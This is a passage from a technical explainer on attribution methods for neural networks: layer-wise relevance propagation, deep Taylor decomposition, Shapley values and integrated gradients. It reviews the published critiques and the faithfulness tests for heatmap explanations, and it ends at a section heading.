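Conservation fixes only the total relevance, not how to divide it among a photograph's many thousands of pixels. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two absurd methods that conserve relevance. One spreads the score evenly over the picture, whatever the picture shows, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. In the small network of the previous section, with inputs 1 and 2 and a score of 5, any pair $(a,\,5-a)$ conserves the total, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the score.

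Forbidding negative relevance does not help much, since neither absurd method produces any. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can list every property a good heatmap should have. They proposed starting from a mathematical account of what a contribution is and deriving the rules from it.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Their account uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes at that point. For a score $f$, an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a chosen point $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$,

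$$f(\mathbf{x})=f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}(x_i-\tilde x_i)+\text{remainder}.$$

If the score at $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is zero, the first term disappears and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is a root point. Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky untouched. The two pictures then differ only in the building, so only its pixels receive relevance.

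Searching for a root of the whole network's function is slow and may fail, and the nearest root may differ too little from the photograph to be meaningful. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron as a function of the activations $x_j$ in the layer below, finds a root of that function, and keeps the first-order terms.

Suppose first that the neuron's relevance equals its activation, so that $R_k=\max(0,\sum_j x_jw_{jk}+b_k)$, with a bias $b_k$ that is zero or negative. While the neuron is active, its slope with respect to $x_j$ is the weight $w_{jk}$, so the first-order term for $j$ is $w_{jk}(x_j-\tilde x_j)$. To find a root, start at the actual activations and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. The root is then $\tilde x_j=x_j-t\,v_j$, where $t=R_k/\sum_{j'}v_{j'}w_{j'k}$ is the distance travelled.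 Putting this into the first-order term gives

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{v_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}v_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k.$$

The shares add up to $R_k$ for any direction that reaches a root, but the size of each share depends on the direction. In the small network, the hidden neuron $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2)$, which has activation 1, illustrates how much the shares can vary.

| Direction of the search | Root point | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
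|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all inputs towards zero | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | Basic rule |
| Take the shortest way to a root | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 | Squared weights |
| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ |
| Move each input towards its least favourable limit (here 0 or 4) | (0.67, 2.67) | 0.67 | 0.33 | Pixel rule |

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring the root to be something the layer below could produce. ReLU neurons never output negative numbers, which often rules out the nearest root. For $h_1$, which adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, the nearest root is (−0.5, 0.5), and no ReLU neuron can output −0.5. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights keeps all inputs non-negative, so they choose this direction for ReLU layers. It gives the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, or the alpha=1 rule for short.

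The basic rule's root, at zero, would also be permitted without the requirement that relevance never be negative. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement amounts to assuming a network without contradictory evidence. Yet $x_2$ reduces $h_2$, and the alpha=1 rule assigns it no relevance because the derivation ruled out negative evidence at the start.

Pixels need a rule of their own because their values have an upper and a lower limit and may be negative, depending on how the programmer coded the colours. If $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that pixel $i$ can take, the pixel rule is

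$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'}w_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j,$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. Unlike the basic rule, it can give relevance to a black pixel coded as 0. Such a pixel receives relevance from every active neuron to which it has a negative weight, since a brighter pixel would have held that neuron down.

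In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance no longer equals its activation. Montavon and colleagues assume it is the activation times a positive factor that hardly changes as the activations in the layer below change. The same derivation then applies at every layer and gives the alpha=1 rule everywhere except at the pixels.

Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on pairs of handwritten digits, where a network had to detect a target digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Sensitivity analysis put much of its relevance at the empty border of the picture. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the total relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition with the pixel rule conserved the total and covered the target digit. On photographs, it gave similar heatmaps for two quite different networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet,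 without any adjustment. LRP needed different hand-picked settings for each network, but its heatmaps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left it to future work to explain why LRP did better.

### The objection to the root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the root points lack the properties the derivation needs. A ReLU network is linear within each patch of its input space, but its slopes change from one patch to the next, so the first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same patch as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted patch, and nothing in the propagation rules keeps the roots inside it.

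Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a three-layer network with random weights, ten neurons per layer and no positive biases. They computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs and compared the network's slopes at each root with those at the input. Under all four rules they tried, the slopes differed at some roots, which means those roots lay in another patch. At some roots the network gave exactly the same output as for the original input, so these roots can't explain the output. The network was tiny and untrained, but they needed only one counterexample, and deeper networks generally have far more patches.

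A related problem is that the factor that is supposed to stay nearly constant can change a lot, as the small network shows. With inputs (1, 2), $h_1$ has an activation of 3, and the alpha=1 rule gives it a relevance of 5. With inputs (2, 1), its activation is still 3, but the score and the relevance of $h_1$ both fall to 2.5. The factor halves because $h_2$ rises from 1 to 3.5. One neighbour will matter less in a layer with hundreds of neurons, but the derivation puts no limit on the error.

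Sixt and Landgraf also argue that the theory has a problem whether or not the root points move with the input. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves within its patch, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. With the root at zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the formula contains an extra term for their movement, and a person could justify any heatmap by choosing that movement suitably.

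The second half of the dilemma is a little unfair to Montavon and colleagues, who did not choose their roots freely. They required roots to be permitted activations and relevance to be non-negative, which rules out many choices. But these requirements do not follow from Taylor's theorem, and they do not single out one root. In the table above, the last three rows all meet both requirements for the same neuron.

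In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek had already defended the alpha=1 rule against the charge that it ignores a network's later layers, but their evidence, how well its heatmaps found the right objects, does not answer this criticism. A more modest claim for the theory survives. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes the rules of LRP as heuristics that people can interpret as a deep Taylor decomposition, and Montavon and colleagues wrote in their 2017 survey that the two correspond "in some cases". Bach and colleagues had published the alpha-beta rule before anyone derived it. On this view, the theory helps people understand some of the rules, but tests have to justify using them.

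### Different rules at different depths

Most users now combine several rules in one network. The overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) recommends the basic rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle layers, and the newer gamma rule in the lower layers, where it spreads relevance more evenly over a feature.

The gamma rule increases the positive weights by a factor before dividing the relevance. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gives a version with a small stabiliser in the denominator. Without the stabiliser it is

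$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{x_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k.$$

With $\gamma=0$ the gamma rule is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha=1 rule. In the small network, $\gamma=1$ gives the inputs relevances of 1.21 and 3.79, which lie between the basic rule's 0 and 5 and the alpha=1 rule's 1.67 and 3.33. Negative evidence still counts, but the user can reduce its weight by increasing $\gamma$.

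The argument for the mixture is mostly informal. Sixt and Landgraf criticize it for appealing to vague properties such as "spurious variations", and they quote the chapter's advice to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable. That advice is reasonable for designing a display, but it is a weak criterion for choosing between two accounts of what a network did, because the account people find easier to understand may be the wrong one.

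Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, noted that mixing rules had become common on the basis of human observation alone, and they set out to replace such impressions with measurements. They used the epsilon or basic rule in the top layers, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and often a flat rule in the layers nearest the pixels. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

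One of their photographs contains a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. When they applied a single rule throughout the network, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" marked much the same areas. The mixture of rules separated the two animals. Using the flat rule in more layers changed the cat's heatmap from the pattern of its fur to a blurred patch over the whole animal. The user therefore chooses the scale of the explanation as well as the rule.

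Kohlbrenner and colleagues made their measurements on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, 50,000 from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. They computed the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the box of the object in question. The mixture located objects better than a single rule by this measure, and they concluded that it also represents the model's reasoning better.

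The first conclusion is sounder than the second. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, its heatmap should show relevance outside the box, but such a heatmap would do worse on this measure. To check for this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or its background, and found that covering the object lowered the network's score more. This shows that the networks relied mainly on the objects on average, but not necessarily in every photograph. The study also did not include the gamma rule, so its results support mixing rules in general but not the particular mixture in the 2019 chapter.

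More direct evidence on the gamma rule comes from networks that process graphs, in which nodes stand for things such as genes and links for their interactions. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tested the rules on artificial data with a signal planted in known nodes. When the signal formed a clear structure, the epsilon and gamma rules put about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on those nodes and outperformed the alpha-beta and alpha=1 rules. When the signal was very sparse, no rule put more than about 23 percent on them. The gamma rule had no clear advantage over the older epsilon rule, which the study used for the rest of its analysis.

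The best choice varies with the network. Montavon and colleagues report that $\alpha=2$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha=1$ was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) points out that mixing rules also makes LRP harder to use, because someone has to assign a rule to every layer.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Two rival methods start from axioms, properties that any fair division should have. Shapley values come from the theory of games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Switch the inputs on one at a time, in some order, and record how much the score changes when input $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

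$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $S$ runs over every group of inputs that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values. The other inputs take values from a baseline, such as a black image or typical training examples.

In the small network with a baseline of zero, $x_1$ alone gives a score of 0, $x_2$ alone gives 4, and both together give 5. If $x_1$ joins first it adds nothing, and if it joins second it adds 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. That leaves 4.5 for $x_2$. The Shapley value of $x_1$ includes half of the one-point drop that the basic rule misses.

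Integrated gradients use slopes instead of switching inputs on and off. They follow the straight line from a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the actual input and average the slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\mathbf{x}'+t(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)\,dt.$$

With a baseline of zero, $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 5 in the small network, the same as under the basic rule. The two methods agree in any ReLU network without biases, because its slopes do not change along a straight line from zero. Changing the baseline changes the result. If the baseline is (0, 1), which has a score of 2, $x_1$ receives 0.67 and $x_2$ receives 2.33. These add up to 3, the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

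Four axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely. The values must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score (completeness), and an input that never affects the score must get zero. Two inputs with interchangeable roles must get equal values, and when two models are added together, each input's values must add too. Integrated gradients satisfy corresponding axioms for continuous inputs, yet the two methods disagree about $x_1$. The usual axioms narrow the choice of methods considerably, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that they tend to lead to similar results. But they still allow more than one division, and they don't specify the baseline.

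No comparable set of axioms singles out one LRP rule, and some LRP rules violate the axiom about unused inputs. Consider a network that computes $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with three hidden neurons. The first two always cancel, so $x_1$ has no effect on the output. When both inputs are 1, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the basic rule all give $x_1$ a score of zero. The gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ gives it a third of the total score and the alpha=1 rule gives it half, because both rules weight the positive contribution more heavily than the negative one that cancels it.

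| Method | Adds up to | Input with no effect | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | the score, if there are no biases | gets zero | one forward and one backward pass |
| LRP, alpha=1 rule | the score, if there are no biases | may get relevance | one forward and one backward pass |
| Shapley values | the score minus the baseline score | gets zero | up to $2^d$ forward passes |
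| Integrated gradients | the score minus the baseline score | gets zero | one gradient for each step along the line |

The methods need very different amounts of computation. Exact Shapley values for ten inputs need 1,024 evaluations of the network. For a small picture of 28 by 28 pixels, that number has more than 200 digits, so programs have to take samples or switch whole groups of pixels at once. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) estimated Shapley values for data in tables by averaging over 100 baseline examples and 500 groups of inputs, and they approximated integrated gradients with 20 steps.

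### An impossibility theorem, and whether LRP escapes it

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the axioms can work against the user. Suppose someone wants to know how a model responds when one input changes within a certain distance of its present value. They might ask whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the chance of a loan. Call the two possible behaviours A and B. The user sees only the explanation and guesses from it. Let $p_A$ be the probability of a right guess in the worst case among models that behave as A, and $p_B$ the same for B. For every explanation method that is complete and linear, and for every way of guessing,

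$$p_A+p_B\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives a half and a half. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's value depends only on its own function.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline sometimes lies outside the distance in question. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to include functions that behave as A or B nearby and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

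A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the value assigned to the input to equal the model's score minus the baseline score. Suppose the model scores 5 when the input is 10, and 0 at a baseline of 0. The function can bend anywhere between those points, so it may be rising or falling at 10, but the assigned value is 5 either way. Linearity extends this result to models with many inputs.

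The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but on images every method they tried was close to chance. They did not test LRP.

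The theorem does not directly cover LRP. LRP has no baseline and its relevances add up to the score itself, so it is not complete in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which are complete and linear. But such a network does not meet the theorem's assumption about rich models. Doubling all its inputs doubles its score, so the score cannot vary freely between zero and the input. In a network with biases, the version of the basic rule that equals gradient times input no longer adds up to the score, though for a nonzero input it correctly shows whether a very small increase would raise or lower the score. The alpha=1 rule falls outside the theorem because it is not linear. In the network with the two cancelling neurons, it gives relevance to an input that has no effect on the score.

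Even so, the theorem is a reason not to read a zero as "no effect" or a positive value as "more of this would raise the score", and both readings fail for LRP in the small network. The basic rule gives $x_1$ zero, although removing it lowers the score by one point. The alpha=1 rule gives it 1.67, although a small increase in it leaves the score unchanged.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a newer paper, gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs, whether from LRP or any other method, can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels do. Training can then produce equally good models that rely on different inputs, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the next. Losing stability matters to someone who wants to learn about the data, such as a biologist looking for important genes,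 but much less to someone who wants to explain one particular network.

For narrow questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects a score, detecting an effect more than 90 percent of the time and never raising a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the score cannot change too abruptly, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together.

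## How can one tell whether a heatmap shows what the network used?

A heatmap that looks sensible may still be wrong, and researchers cannot check it against the right answer because they don't already know what the network used. They therefore test indirectly for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computed. One such test is to change the input and run the network again.

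### The perturbation test

If the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest did produce the score, destroying them should make the score fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a procedure. The program divides the photograph into small patches and ranks them by relevance. It fills the highest-ranked patch with random colours, runs the network again and records the score, then does the same with the next patch, leaving the earlier damage in place. The result is the average drop over all the steps:

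$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(\mathbf{x}^{(0)})-f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(0)}$ is the original photograph, $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all photographs. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A larger value is better.

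Suppose a photograph has a score of 10, and altering one heatmap's first three patches in order lowers it to 7, 5 and 4. Counting the 0 before any patch is altered, the drops from the original score are 0, 3, 5 and 6, which average 3.5. Another heatmap lists the same patches in a different order, and the score falls to 9, 7 and 4, for an average drop of 2.5. Both end at the same score, but the first heatmap has the larger average drop because it ranks the important patch earlier.

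Samek and colleagues replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157 percent of the picture. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance in the replacement colours. They tested 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, using one network trained on objects and another on scenes. Besides LRP and sensitivity analysis, they tested a random ranking and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal back through the weights and drops negative values along the way.

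LRP had the largest average drop on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule. Sensitivity analysis did worse than the random ranking on the SUN397 scenes. The network used for these scenes had been trained on other photographs, from MIT Places, where sensitivity analysis beat the random ranking, at least for the first patches. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's slopes are unreliable for images unlike its training data.

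### The three experiments of 2017

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Samek and colleagues used the same test to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis. For photographs, they tested GoogLeNet on the first 5,040 images of an ImageNet collection, again replacing 9-by-9 patches with random values. The score fell much faster when they followed LRP's ranking. They published the results as curves, without a table of figures. For a photograph of a coffee cup, LRP's heatmap marked the cup's elliptical shape. For one of a volcano, it marked the outline of the mountain, while sensitivity analysis also gave high values to the empty sky.

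The text experiment used a network that sorts messages from online newsgroups by topic. The researchers deleted the top-ranked words from 4,154 documents by setting the corresponding inputs to zero, then measured how far the network's accuracy fell. It fell further when LRP ranked the words than when the other method did. In a message that the network correctly assigned to a medical newsgroup, both methods marked "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". LRP also showed that "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against the medical topic.

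Sensitivity analysis gives scores without a sign, which may explain part of this result. It may rank "Shuttle" near the top even though deleting the word should make the medical answer more likely, and in this test that increase counts against the method.

The video experiment was only an illustration. It used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, rather than a deep network. The classifier worked from the movement of blocks in compressed video and correctly recognised a person doing a sit-up. The LRP heatmap marked the blocks around the upper body, with higher relevance in frames where the person moved up or down. This is plausible, but the researchers did not perturb the video or show a sensitivity analysis heatmap for comparison.

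In the two measured experiments, LRP beat only sensitivity analysis, a weak baseline because it is not designed to find what produced the score. A comparison with gradient times input, which often matches LRP's basic rule, would have been more informative. The 2015 study also compared LRP with deconvolution and the random ranking, but the inventors of LRP carried out both studies.

### Unfamiliar images and the retraining test

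A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the score falls, the squares may have covered important pixels, or the network may handle such pictures badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

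Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every photograph in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs. If the heatmaps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until the informative inputs began to be removed.

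On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back. None of the three beat a simple edge filter that does not use the network. The best methods, by a clear margin, were two that compute a heatmap for each of 15 noisy copies of a photograph and then combine the squares of the heatmaps or take their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, so the poor result for integrated gradients, which is closely related to LRP's basic rule, is only indirect evidence about LRP.

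One problem with ROAR is that the retrained network is not the network that the heatmap explains. Suppose a network recognises horses by a watermark in the corner of the photograph, and a faithful heatmap highlights the watermark. ROAR removes the watermark and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the horse itself and is just as accurate. The heatmap then scores badly even though it is correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, for example when they form the shape of a bird.

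Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a heatmap can improve its ROAR result. Blurring cannot add information about the network, since the filter has no access to it. Yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of the test that changes how the pixels are removed. This is probably because the pixels removed using a blurred heatmap form something closer to a block, and removing a block lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71 percent accurate when half the pixels were removed at scattered random positions, but only 28 percent accurate when a single random block of the same size was removed.

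The other way to deal with unfamiliar images is to damage them less conspicuously, for example by blurring a patch instead of filling it with noise. But the choice of replacement matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on whether the removed pixels were replaced with, for example, noise, a single colour, a local average or shuffled pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, also lists patch size and the choice of which class's score to follow as decisions that affect the outcome.

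*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) introduced a deletion test that keeps the altered images within the network's training distribution, and used it to rank 23 methods. Integrated gradients had done worse than chance under ROAR but could outperform several popular methods on this test, so a method's rank means little without a description of the test used. The study also found that the sign of the relevance mattered more than researchers had assumed.

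### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the new heatmaps with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training photographs and trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the real categories.

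Plain gradients passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their gradients to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed. Its heatmaps showed a neat outline of a bird even when the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. (Researchers later found a bug in the code that had made the failure look more complete than it was, but guided backpropagation still failed after they corrected it.)

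The result was mixed for gradient times input, and therefore for the basic rule wherever the two agree. The bird remained visible after the weights in several groups of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the input copies some of the photograph into the heatmap. But the signs became random almost immediately. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings dropped to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, and stayed higher when they ignored them. Someone who looks at where the colour is, but not at whether it is red or blue, could easily mistake a random network's heatmap for a real explanation.

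### How positive-only rules lose the later layers

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the alpha=1 rule, which passes on only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested it in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) and found that its heatmaps barely depend on the network's later layers, which decide between a cat and a dog.

The cause is repeated averaging. Take a network with two neurons in each layer, and suppose that the alpha=1 rule always gives 60 percent of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other one. Passing relevance down one layer then means multiplying by the matrix

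$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Difference at the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
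| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.00032 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth of its previous size, so after five layers only 0.03 percent remains and the two heatmaps look identical. Every layer conserves the total, so checking for conservation does not detect this loss.

Negative shares can prevent this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

also conserves the total, since each column adds up to 1, but it doubles the difference at every layer. After five layers the difference is 32 times as large as at the start. This keeps the two answers apart, but it also magnifies small irregularities, which is one way to see why the basic rule gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks.

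Real layers have thousands of neurons, and each layer has a different matrix. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries still approaches a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying any starting relevance by a rank-1 matrix gives the same pattern, and only its overall size or sign can change. Differences in size disappear when the program scales the colours. The convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood.

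Sixt and colleagues tested three trained networks on 200 photographs each. They started from two random sets of relevance in a late layer, propagated both down through the network, and measured how similar the resulting patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the $\alpha=1$ rule, the typical similarity was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. In the larger VGG-16 network, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly indistinguishable. The setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ lets some negative relevance through, but its heatmaps also converged.

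Only the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image, produced heatmaps that did not converge. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other as it passes them back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT's heatmaps converged too.

The fault had gone largely unnoticed because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap that marks whatever stands out will usually mark the right thing. Many people who had noticed that heatmaps for different classes looked alike had proposed fixes without finding the cause.

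One such repair is the mixture of rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended. It helped in VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers at the top. The basic rule carried the difference between classes through those layers, and the heatmap changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights. But only whole regions became stronger or weaker, while the details inside them stayed the same. The mixture did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, and their proof does not cover it because the rule keeps some negative contributions.

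### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising weights is a poor way to rank methods. They compared weight randomisation with a perturbation test on three networks and 1,000 photographs. In the perturbation test, which replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred copies, LRP and guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. When they randomised the weights, the order was roughly the reverse.

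One reason is that noisy heatmaps do well on the test. It measures how similar two heatmaps are, and two pictures of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as pictures can be. A method that produced random dots would get an excellent result even though it explained nothing. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their success in the test may come from noise rather than sensitivity to what the network learned.

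The other reason is that randomising the weights in the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the weights above them are. Strongly active channels will probably still contribute strongly when the weights above them are random. Many networks also contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34 that had a skip connection around it, the output scores remained closely related to the original ones. A faithful heatmap should then remain similar too, as the LRP heatmaps did.

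Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They would use the test only to check whether a heatmap changes at all, not to rank the methods whose heatmaps do change. They also concede that perturbation tests are imperfect, because damaged images are implausible and different kinds of damage give different results.

This is a good answer to anyone who ranks methods by their similarity scores, but it does not answer the main criticism from Sixt and colleagues. The cat and the spaniel gave the same heatmap in a fully trained network, with no randomized weights. The success of guided backpropagation also somewhat weakens the perturbation test. If a method that largely ignores the upper layers can do well on that test, then a heatmap can find pixels that matter to the score without showing why the network chose one class over another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors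 in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a related view, arguing that such heatmaps show the information in the input that the network used for its decision, not how much each pixel contributed.

### Tests with known right answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a task in which they know where the evidence is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. A network must name the shape, and the background gives no clue to the answer, so any relevance a heatmap assigns to the background is a mistake. In a photograph of a bird, the network may have good reason to use the branch or the sky. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark that Arras, Osman and Samek used to defend the alpha=1 rule, follows the same principle, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) extends it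 to measurements over time by hiding a short, informative pattern in a background signal.

Even when we know where the evidence in an image is, a particular network may use only part of it. If any one corner is enough to recognise a triangle, one network may rely on the top corner and another on the left. A heatmap that marks only the top corner would be right for the first network and wrong for the second, but comparing it with the whole triangle would give the same result for both.

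FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, tests more directly what the network used. Each bird consists of separate parts, some of which determine its species. According to *ConEx* (2026), the benchmark changes the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail in a controlled way to find out how important each part is. It is then used to check whether a heatmap covers all the important parts, whether it covers only those, and whether it distinguishes between species. The alpha=1 rule did very badly at the same kind of distinction with the cat and the spaniel.

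*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that researchers can trust the known answers only if they also build the network by hand, because a trained network may solve an artificial task in an unexpected way. The network with two cancelling neurons in the previous section is a small example of such a test. However, these hand-built networks are small and simple, and a method that handles them correctly may still fail on a network with millions of weights.

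A test can also be circular. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes one approach that takes its right answers from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs. Such a test measures only how closely other methods agree with LIME, whose own correctness is disputed.

### The comparisons of 2025 and 2026

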